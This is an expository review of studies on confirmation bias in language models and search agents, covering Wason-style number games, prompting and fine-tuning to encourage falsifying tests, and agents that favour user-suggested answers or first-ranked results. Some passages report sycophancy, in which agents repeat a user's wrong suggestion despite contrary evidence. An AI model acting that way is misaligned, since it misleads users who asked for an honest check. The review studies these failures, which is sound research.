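In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Wason's game on eight models. They tested three of them, all Qwen3 models, with thinking mode both off and on, for eleven settings in total.

Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". The model guesses the rule, proposes a triple, is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. Unlike Wason's students, the model is never told whether a guess is right, so it can learn only from its tests. Each setting had 80 games. A game counts as a success if any guess is right, even one the model later abandons, which somewhat favors a model that changes its guess often.

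To classify the tests, Jhaveri and colleagues had another language model turn each guess into a short Python function, then ran the function on the next triple. A person checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with 197. The researchers calculated the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests across all 80 games combined, counting tests in each game only up to the first correct guess.

| Model | Success, thinking off | Ratio, thinking off | Success, thinking on | Ratio, thinking on |
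|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | – | – | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 73% | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, so the model ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones in every setting. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its first guess, before running any tests. It never found the rule in the other 71 games, despite running 45 tests in each.

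These ratios aren't comparable to Wason's 0.24. Wason averaged over students and stopped at their first announcement, whereas these ratios pool the tests from all games, and a game that a model never solves adds all 45 of its tests. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, about 86% of the tests came from unsolved games.

Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to some of these games. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But the test set includes narrow rules such as "all cube numbers" and "all prime numbers", and some rules are special cases of others. If the hidden rule is "descending" and the model guesses that the last number is the smallest, the triple 5-9-1 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it disproves the guess. Under the ratio, that useful test would count as a sign of bias.

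### Whether less bias explains more success

Within each mode, settings with higher ratios tended to have higher success rates. Jhaveri and colleagues see this as a sign that reducing the bias could improve performance. But all three Qwen3 models had higher success rates and lower ratios with thinking mode on than with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the ratio was 0.14 with thinking mode on and 0.50 with it off.

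Discounting lucky first guesses makes the contrast sharper. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B had the right rule in 23% of games before any test and in 33% by the end, a gain of 10 percentage points. With thinking on, it went from 15% to 41%, a gain of 26 points, while a much smaller proportion of its tests were incompatible with its own guess. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains from thinking mode did not come from reduced confirmation bias. A model that reasons at length may draw better conclusions from the same results. Some incompatible tests with thinking off may also have been accidents, since the models wrote only about seven or eight tokens per turn and could easily have proposed a triple that broke their own guess by mistake.

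The correlation within each mode could also arise because some models think of the hidden rules more readily, and so succeed for reasons unrelated to their tests. To check this, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. The ratio still correlated with success, though only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.34).

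The same check included a prompt that encourages incompatible tests. It roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but the first model's success rate stayed at 79% and the second's rose only from 77% to 79%. The games allowed only four tests and five guesses, so there was less to gain from a better strategy.

Listing the candidates may have mattered more than the prompt. When Qwen3-32B had the list but not the prompt, its ratio was 1.00, compared with 0.14 in the main experiment. The games differed in length and starting triples, so this comparison is only suggestive. But the result fits the information formula, because a reasoner has little reason to run an incompatible test until it has a rival hypothesis that predicts a different result.

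### Two prompts borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two ways of changing how the models test, both taken from experiments with people.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt instructs the model to pick one feature of the example, construct a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test whether it still fits. Given 12, −36, −36, the model might pick the equality of the last two numbers and try a triple in which they differ. If that triple fits, the feature probably doesn't matter. The prompt also instructs the model to test triples that "both confirm and contradict" its current hypothesis.

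The Dual-Goal prompt requires the model to find and state two rules, one for DAX triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for MED triples, which don't. After each test, the model receives "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which this change of labels greatly improved people's success, but participants ran even fewer incompatible tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and looked for examples that fitted each. Trying to confirm the second hypothesis served the same purpose as trying to disprove the first. Jhaveri and colleagues compare each triple only with the DAX rule, so a triple that a model picks as an example of MED normally counts as incompatible in their scoring.

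The abstract of *Failing to Falsify* describes results for eleven models, then reports that such prompts raised success "from 42% to 56% on average". In the published results, those averages cover only the six settings with thinking on. Across all eleven, success rose from 32% to 39%. The table gives simple averages across settings.

| | No added strategy | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
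| Success, thinking on | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Ratio, thinking on | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Success, thinking off | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Ratio, thinking off | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With thinking on, both prompts produced statistically significant increases in the success rate and the ratio. With thinking off, neither prompt changed the ratio significantly. Think-in-Opposites still raised the success rate slightly, but Dual-Goal lowered it. Under Dual-Goal, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33% to 10%, and all of its remaining successes were first guesses. Part of that drop came before any testing, because its first guess was right in 10% of games instead of 23%. Having to state two rules at once may have been too much for a model that answers without reasoning.

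Even with thinking on, the ratio is a poor guide to how much a prompt helped. Dual-Goal raised the ratio more than twice as much as Think-in-Opposites did, but their success rates were nearly the same. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio only rose from 0.36 to 0.37. Its traces also became shorter, so extra reasoning can't explain that gain.

The prompts seem to work in different ways, since their effects varied by type of rule. On rules about signs, such as "all positive", Dual-Goal raised average success in thinking mode from 14% to 72%, while Think-in-Opposites raised it only to 26%. On number properties such as being prime, Dual-Goal lowered success from 65% to 57%, while Think-in-Opposites raised it to 71%. Perhaps writing a rule for the excluded triples leads models to consider negative numbers but helps little with primes.

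### Training a model to test differently

A prompt helps only if it fits the task and someone thinks to add it, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to build the habit into the models by fine-tuning. They ran Qwen3 models in thinking mode with the Think-in-Opposites prompt on 1,600 games and collected all 72,000 turns in which the models tested a triple. None of the hidden rules in these games appeared in the evaluation games. They then replaced the prompt with the ordinary instructions and trained the models to produce the same reasoning and triples. The data included unsolved games. It left out the models' guesses, so the models practised choosing tests but not stating rules.

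| Model | Training data | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its own Think-in-Opposites tests | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's ordinary tests | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's Think-in-Opposites tests | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own Think-in-Opposites tests | 64% | 0.33 |

After training on the tests it had run when prompted, each model performed about as well as it had with the prompt. The gain in success was clear for Qwen3-32B but fell just short of statistical significance for Qwen3-8B (p = 0.053). Qwen3-8B gained more from imitating Qwen3-32B's ordinary tests. Its ratio of incompatible tests did not rise significantly, so it must have learned something useful besides running more of them.

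Jhaveri and colleagues used the Blicket test to see whether the habit carries over to a different problem. Developmental psychologists devised the test to study how children learn about causes. Some objects are "blickets", which can turn on a machine. The player puts objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and tries to work out which ones are blickets and what rule the machine follows. This version had four or eight objects, two or three of them blickets. Depending on the rule, the machine turned on when it held at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one.

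The same result can mean different things depending on the machine's rule. Suppose the player puts object A on the machine alone and nothing happens. This shows that A is not a blicket if any one blicket is enough to activate the machine, but it gives almost no information about A if all the blickets have to be there together. A player who assumes the first rule could dismiss a real blicket and never test it in combination with others. The first rule is easier to work out. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), which used a similar machine with up to five objects, every agent was right in every run when any single blicket was enough.

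Qwen3-32B solved 57% of the Blicket games before fine-tuning on number games and 77% after, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34%, a change well within chance. The original Qwen3-32B reached 86% with the Think-in-Opposites prompt adapted to the Blicket test, so fine-tuning on number games gave the model some but not all of the benefit of the prompt.

The mathematics results show the opposite pattern, with a significant gain only for the smaller model. The models attempted competition problems and had up to five more tries at any they got wrong. After the training, Qwen3-8B's final accuracy rose from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on a harder set called Beyond AIME. Qwen3-32B's rose from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

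Before each retry, the researchers told the model that its answer was incorrect and asked it to fix the mistake. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can find a different answer after being told that the first was wrong. It does not show that the model became better at finding its own errors. A problem also counted as solved if any of the six attempts, including the first, was right, so the gap in final accuracy is not due only to self-correction.

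### Newer models in a game with words

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, tested twelve models, including several more recent ones, on a version of Wason's task that uses categories. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, and has to work out the hidden category. All three are vertebrates, but the hidden category is "animal". Bertolazzi and colleagues always drew the items from a category narrower than the hidden one, so that the natural first guess would be too narrow, as in the original task. The player has 20 turns and, like Wason's students, is told whether a guess is right.

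GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the 100 games and GPT-OSS-120B solved 68%. The best model without special training in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Small reasoning models did worse than every non-reasoning model, with Qwen3.5-9B solving 21% and GPT-5-Nano 12%.

The models had to state the hypothesis behind each test, so Bertolazzi and colleagues could count how often a model tested items that fitted its hypothesis. These compatible tests made up 66% to 82% of tests for the non-reasoning models but only 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat, so not all language models favor them. Across the twelve models, those with a higher share of compatible tests tended to have lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.78). Each model also judged, in separate calls, whether its own test items fitted the category, but errors in that feedback had little effect on success.

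Bertolazzi and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Jhaveri and colleagues, for not tracking how each guess relates to the true rule. They had GPT-5-Mini classify this relation at every test, which let them measure how often a test disproved the current guess. That happened in 59% of GPT-OSS-20B's tests, 50% of GPT-5.2-Chat's and 18% of Llama-4-Maverick's. For almost all the models, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, and only an incompatible test could disprove a guess that was too narrow. A model that runs incompatible tests out of habit can therefore do as well in this game as one that recognises when they are needed. Games in which the first guess is usually too broad would distinguish these models, since a good reasoner should then switch to compatible tests.

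GPT-OSS-20B disproved its guesses more often than any other model, yet it was not one of the two most successful. Disproving a guess helps only if the model acts on the result and can think of a better guess. In games they lost, the stronger models often drifted to spelling rules, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of its lost games. Lost games run for all 20 turns, which gives a model more chances to propose an odd rule. But the share of GPT-5.2-Chat's guesses that only partly overlapped with the true category was also 27 percentage points higher in the games it lost than in those it won.

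## Searching documents: what agents look for, open and leave out

A search agent is a language model that can query a search tool, open some of the documents it returns, and search again before answering. Like a player in Wason's game, the agent chooses which evidence to look at, and a document it never finds or opens cannot change its answer. Researchers can use the log of its queries and opened documents to see where a search became one-sided.

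### Five stages of a search

Take the chatbot that suspects a houseplant with yellow leaves is getting too little water. Its search can become one-sided at any of five stages:

- *Query:* it searches for "underwatered houseplant yellow leaves" and never for overwatering.
- *Retrieval:* the search tool returns pages that resemble the query, so most of them are about dry soil.
- *Opening:* the results include a page on root rot, but the agent doesn't open it.
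- *Stopping:* it ends the search after two pages that agree with each other.
- *Answer:* it reads about root rot and leaves it out of the reply.

Some retrieval errors come from the search tool rather than the agent. *FVA-RAG* (2025) points out that developers usually tune search tools to find text similar in meaning to the query. If a question contains a false premise, the most similar documents may be those that share it.

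Bias in the search doesn't always change the final answer. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) examined a fact-checking system that first writes an imaginary fact-check of a claim and uses it to look for real evidence. Across 500 claims, slanting this text for or against the claim changed which documents the system retrieved, but its final verdicts stayed largely the same.

A one-sided answer also does not show which stage produced it. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 questions on debated subjects to public "deep research" products, which search the web at length and write reports with citations. The study counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 95% for Microsoft Copilot's equivalent. Longer lists of sources did not guarantee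 balance. YouChat listed 57 sources per answer on average, three times as many as GPT-5, but 63% of its answers were one-sided.

Many of the questions were one-sided, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A product that replies with reasons why not has done what the user asked. The audit also can't show whether an agent never found the opposing case or found it and left it out.

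### The order of the results

To separate the stages, researchers need to know in advance what the documents contain. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote a program that generated 1,000 fictional worlds. Each has 19 to 29 documents, most of them a sentence or two long. The people and events are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. The program labels every document with the answer it supports. An agent can search by keyword, which returns up to three titles with snippets, and it can open one document at a time until it runs out of tool calls. Xiao and Yu tested ten models, comparing each model's behavior in the same world before and after changing one thing.

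One of Xiao and Yu's questions was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of search results always contained one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one that was irrelevant. When Xiao and Yu put the wrong document ahead of the right one instead of after it, nine models gave the wrong answer more often, by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The tenth model, Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for its result to be reliable.

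In a comparison where the models did not search, the prompt contained the full text of all the evidence, with either a right or a wrong document first. The order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models, but a 7.5-point difference for Qwen3-Next.

The two conditions differ in how much evidence the model sees, as well as in whether it searches. Each world had three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one, so a model that saw them all could follow the majority. An agent had only three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents. If it opened both relevant documents on the first page, it had one supporting each answer. Part of the order effect may therefore come from how agents break ties. Favouring the first result is arbitrary here, although with an ordinary search engine a high rank is some evidence that a page is relevant. An agent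 could also decline to choose, as GLM-5 did in 89% of trials, which helps explain why its order effect was so small.

When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It gave no wrong answers in those 58 trials, but answered wrongly in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Getting the agent to open more documents might remove most of Opus 5's errors, but is less likely to help GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually opened the right one already.

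A single document can also mislead agents outside such tiny worlds. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer, leaving the truthful records and the search tool unchanged. Research agents did not consistently go back to the records to check it.

### Searches that start down a dead end

Xiao and Yu also tested whether earlier work keeps an agent on a bad path. Each answer was at the end of a chain of four documents. Before the agent started, its log already contained up to ten steps along a different chain that led nowhere. Other runs began with an equally long log of irrelevant searches, to measure how much of any effect came from the length of the text alone.

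Qwen3-Next reached the productive documents in every trial when it began with an empty log, in 87% of trials when the log held ten irrelevant steps, and in 23.5% when it held ten steps along the dead end. Seven other models showed a smaller effect, with rates 3.6 to 17.4 points lower after the dead-end log than after the irrelevant one. MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected, and this comparison did not include Fable 5.

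The agents may keep searching for the same organisation simply because a model continues the text it is given, so ten queries about one organisation make an eleventh more likely. The sunk cost effect, people's tendency to persist with a failing project because they have already invested in it, explains the agents' behaviour poorly, since describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference.

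### A wrong suggestion from the user

In a third set of worlds, Xiao and Yu gave the agent a hypothesis to start from. For example, a user might ask who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, say they believed it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and ask the agent to check. Three documents supported the wrong author and three supported the right one. The evidence for the right author was stronger because it came from firsthand records made at the time, while the documents supporting the wrong author were written later. Agents could make up to eight tool calls.

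The table compares runs with the wrong suggestion to runs with no suggestion. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the right answer. The first three columns of figures show falls in percentage points, so a negative number means a rise. The last column covers only runs in which the agent was given the wrong suggestion and opened some counter-evidence.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in retrieving counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Gave the suggested answer after opening it |
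|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The other six lost accuracy for different reasons.

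The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna retrieved some in 76% of trials without a suggestion, but in only 20.5% with the wrong suggestion. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool matches words and shows only three results per page, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" can fill the page with documents about her. Putting the name in the query is a natural way to check the user's claim, and it corresponds to the compatible tests in the number games. It fails here because misleading documents crowd out the others. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the models prefer supporting evidence or merely repeat the user's words.

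Qwen3-Next usually had counter-evidence in its search results but did not open it. When the results included documents with counter-evidence, it opened at least one of them 77% of the time without the suggestion and 39% of the time with it.

MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 found counter-evidence in about three quarters of trials, with or without a suggested wrong answer. They usually opened it, but often gave the suggested answer anyway. The suggestion doesn't account for all of these errors, because MiniMax gave the same wrong answer in 23% of the trials in which it opened counter-evidence without a suggestion.

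A user's suggested answer is also evidence, since people often know something about what they ask. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. Wrong suggestions lowered Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, so it would benefit on balance if at least about three in five suggestions were correct. But the user asked for a check, and Opus 5's results show that an agent can do one without losing accuracy when the suggestion is wrong.

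If this is confirmation bias and any prior belief is enough to cause it, the same pattern should appear when agents state a hypothesis of their own before searching. Xiao and Yu had agents do this, and accuracy changed by between −6 and +9.5 points. The only clear effect was GLM-5's 9.5-point gain. The losses in the table may therefore come partly from trust in the user, or from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever they are talking to. But the comparison is not fair, because the people in these worlds are fictional, so a model has no basis for a guess and no reason to hold on to it. A test with real subjects about which the model is confident but mistaken would be more informative.

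### Telling agents to look at the other side

Xiao and Yu then repeated the wrong-suggestion trials for six models, adding one of two instructions. The "seek disconfirming" instruction was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The "read both sides" instruction was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The figures are percentage-point changes from trials with the wrong suggestion alone.

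| Model | Seek disconfirming: opened counter-evidence | Seek disconfirming: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
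| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The GPT-5.6 models' accuracy rose about as much as the rate at which they opened counter-evidence. The instruction "seek disconfirming" worked better than "read both sides", probably because it calls for a new search. An agent that has seen only one candidate can follow "read both sides" without looking for another.

GLM-5 already opened the counter-evidence almost every time it appeared, yet the "seek disconfirming" instruction raised its accuracy by 30 points, apparently by changing what it did with documents it was already reading. The gain was larger than the drop caused by the user's suggestion, so the instruction must also have corrected mistakes or refusals to choose that the suggestion hadn't caused.

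MiniMax opened more counter-evidence under "seek disconfirming" and became less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't establish why. The instruction may sometimes mislead an agent that is already leaning toward the right answer, because evidence against its leading hypothesis is then evidence for a wrong one. An agent that weighs documents well would not be harmed by this, but MiniMax often gave the wrong answer even with the right document open. These exploratory tests on a few models don't support a rule for matching instructions to faults, but they do show that the number of opposing documents an agent opens is an unreliable measure of whether an instruction has helped.

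### Agents that start from their own mistake

Tiny worlds and keyword search make it easy for one name to dominate a page of results. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used a more realistic collection, BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and about 100,000 web documents. For a more natural starting point, they took a wrong answer that a model had given without any documents and placed it in the conversation as the assistant's tentative guess before the model searched.

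On 100 questions, the guess raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy changed much less, from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, so answers repeating the guess mostly replaced other failures.

The wrong guess affected retrieval differently from how a wrong guess affected GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither agent became less likely to find the page that contained the answer. Adding the guess changed which pages Qwen3.5 retrieved about as much as rerunning it without the guess did. The contrast with Luna could be due to the search tool, which here matched meaning instead of exact words, to the different models, or to the guess coming from the assistant.

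The agents that repeated the guess failed at different points. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs had the right page in their results, but only three opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs found it.

To locate the obstacle, Pagadala and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on about 25 questions per agent, with and without the wrong guess. When they put the page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a document with the decisive information in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with an on-topic passage that lacked the answer.

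Nemotron gained less, largely because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and returned no answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 cases where it gave a readable answer.

When each search listed 20 results instead of five, the agents retrieved a larger share of the documents containing the answer (up 8.6 points), but they were no more likely to open the right page. Accuracy rose by only an estimated 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

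Some models also fail to revise an answer even after reading the right passage. Pagadala and colleagues removed the search tool and supplied passages containing the answer. Nemotron lost 16.1 points when its earlier mistake was stated confidently, and 32.9 when a user insisted on the mistake. Three other models lost at most 2 points from the confident statement.

### When to stop

Nemotron's endless searches and Opus 5's brief ones raise the question of how an agent should decide when to stop. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) proposes basing the decision on the evidence found. The method lists the facts needed to answer a question, and after each search a small model checks whether the documents found so far support all of them.

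By this standard, an agent with 7 billion parameters stopped too early on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the benchmark. For the 511 such questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, Roh and Han made the agent continue until it had support for each fact or had used its eight rounds. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 16% to 32%. A 3-billion-parameter agent tended to search too long, using its whole budget on 78% to 88% of questions. Their check tests for missing support but not for counter-evidence, so an agent could pass it with a one-sided set of documents.

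Telling an agent more about its situation does not easily fix this. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), permission to answer without evidence made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but did not make it more sensitive to whether its searches were finding anything useful. A counter showing the remaining budget led models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer on their last permitted action.

Larger models can also stop too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites designed to steer them. In its hardest set, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages when there was a better one further down. Stopping after a few good options is a weakness when someone with an interest in the sale decides what appears on the first page, though it is sensible if that page is a fair sample of the rest.

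An agent may need to keep searching even after it has found balanced evidence. *GraphEcho* (2026) describes an agent that has found one source supporting a claim and one refuting it. "Mixed" is the right verdict if those are the only two sources, but the wrong one if four more remain and all of them support the claim. The agent sees the same evidence in both cases, so it needs some idea of what it hasn't read.

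### Allowing for how the documents were chosen

A one-sided search misleads mainly when the reader treats its results as a fair sample. Suppose someone gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and looks only for documents that support it. A determined search might find at least one such document for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, finding one raises the probability only to 54%. But if a document picked at random would support a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, a reader who mistakes the document for a random pick will raise the probability to 73%.

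The same search can also be very informative, because the probability falls to 20% if it finds no support at all. Looking only for support is therefore reasonable for someone who pays attention to how hard that support was to find.

Economists call the failure to allow for how evidence was selected *selection neglect*. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) cites experiments by Benjamin Enke in which most people either ignored the selection completely or allowed for it fully. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) applies the idea to people who use search engines. Their slanted queries do harm because the engine returns whatever matches and they don't allow for the slant in the results.

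Software can partly correct for a search agent's choice of documents, because it can record how likely the agent was to pick each one. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a method for estimating what a whole collection supports from the few documents an agent reads. Each document has a score between −1 (fully against the claim) and +1 (fully for it), and the method estimates the average score of the collection.

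For example, a collection might have five documents, two supporting the claim (+1 each) and three opposing it (−1 each), so the average score is −0.2. The agent opens two documents and, to keep the sums simple, may open the same one twice. Each time, it has a 35% chance of picking each supporting document and a 10% chance of picking each opposing one. The correction divides each opened document's score by the number of documents times the chance of picking that document. A supporting document therefore counts as 1/(5 × 0.35), or about +0.57, and an opposing one as −1/(5 × 0.10), or −2. Opposing documents count for more because the agent was less likely to pick them.

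| Documents opened | Chance | Plain average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting | 49% | +1 | +0.57 |
| One of each | 42% | 0 | −0.71 |
| Two opposing | 9% | −1 | −2 |
| Mean over many searches | | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The plain average suggests that the collection supports the claim on the whole. The corrected average gives the right figure, but only over many searches. A single corrected result can be far off, such as −2, which isn't a possible score. In this example, the corrected figure misses the target by 0.76 on average, slightly more than the plain average's 0.74.

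Xiao and colleagues therefore add two refinements. They first predict every document's score from information available before the search, and apply the correction only to the errors in those predictions. The full formula is:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (score − prediction) / (N × p × s)

Here N is the number of documents, K is the maximum number of rounds, p is the chance of picking the document, and s is the chance that the search would last until that round. The sum covers the documents the agent opened. The estimate then moves part of the way back towards the average prediction, which makes it less erratic but adds some bias. If the predictions in the example are all 0 and the estimate moves halfway back, the average miss falls to 0.38.

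They tested this on 200 questions from MS2, a set of medical reviews, where each score reflects whether a study found that an outcome increased or decreased. The correction reduced the average error by 9.2%, from 0.174 for the plain average to 0.158. Without the step back towards the prediction, the error was 0.189, worse than with no correction.

On Open Deep Research, a public agent that searched documents about 36 debated claims, the correction reduced the error by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229. Most of that improvement came from the predictions, since averaging them and ignoring everything the agent read gave an error of 0.240. In another test on the same claims, with up to ten rounds of searching, a simpler method had an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for the correction. The simpler method moved the plain average three quarters of the way towards the typical score of other questions.

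The method also needs a fixed list of documents, a record of the probabilities, and a nonzero chance of picking each document. If the agent could never have reached one of the five documents in the example, that document's score can't be recovered, and the average can only be narrowed to a range 0.4 wide. On the open web, nobody has the full list. Even an exact average doesn't establish whether a claim is true, since more documents may support a popular mistake than its correction.

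A corrected estimate also can't measure how much the search method mattered. Suppose a different ranking gives each opposing document a 30% chance and each supporting one a 5% chance. The plain average then tends towards −0.8 instead of +0.4, and that difference of 1.2 is the real effect of the ranking on what the agent reads. But the corrected average tends towards −0.2 under both rankings, because the correction removes the ranking's influence, so someone comparing the two corrected figures would wrongly conclude that the ranking had no effect.

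To measure that effect, researchers have to compare searches the agent controls with searches it doesn't. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, varying whether the agent or chance picked the documents and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search lasted ten rounds. The effect of letting the agent pick was fairly repeatable from run to run, at about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The difference between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with this effect, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models. The repeatability of the effect of letting the agent decide when to stop was only 0.10, so researchers can learn little from a few runs on one question about whether the agent's stopping rule slants what it reads.

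## Contrary evidence that is noticed but not used

A search agent can open a document that contradicts its answer and keep the answer anyway, as MiniMax M2.5 often did in Xiao and Yu's trials. A better search would not have prevented those errors. To study this failure separately from search failures, researchers give a model the contrary evidence directly. They also have to know how the model should respond, because keeping an answer is sometimes right.

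### Rules with exceptions

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds by default until an exception turns up. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but drops that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The paper's program, DeReLab, generates sets of such rules, gives the objects invented names so that a model can't answer from memory, and computes the right answer after every new fact.

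A short conversation of this kind might begin with three statements: the Kitylu is red, red objects are generally cubic, and cubic objects are generally heavy. The model has to say whether this information supports the claim that the Kitylu is heavy. The right answer is yes. New facts then arrive one at a time:

| New fact | Right answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Kitylu is cubic. | Yes | Strengthening |
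| The Kitylu is an exception to the rule that cubic objects are heavy. | No | Weakening |
| The Kitylu is made of tin. | No | No effect |

After each fact, the model first answers yes, no or unknown, and then labels the fact's effect. To measure bias, Sadhu and colleagues took the points where the model's previous answer was yes and calculated:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts

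A model that answers yes throughout the example is correct after the first fact and wrong after the second. If it did this in every conversation, its accuracy would be 1 after supporting facts and 0 after defeating ones, a gap of 1. A model that is equally accurate after both kinds of fact has a gap of 0.

They tested nine models, one of them with thinking mode both off and on. Besides default rules like these, they used inheritance tasks, in which members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks them. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and task they could test. The table shows some of the results for default rules.

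| Model | Right after supporting facts | Right after defeating facts | Bias gap | Defeating facts labelled "weakening" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 85.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 70.8% |

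A large gap can appear even if a model does not prefer supporting evidence. After a supporting fact, the right answer is the one the model has just given, so a model that repeats its last answer is correct even if it ignores the fact. The analysis leaves out cases where a model has answered no and a new fact restores the claim. Those cases would help distinguish a model that keeps its current belief, which would still answer no, from one that tends to answer yes, which would switch.

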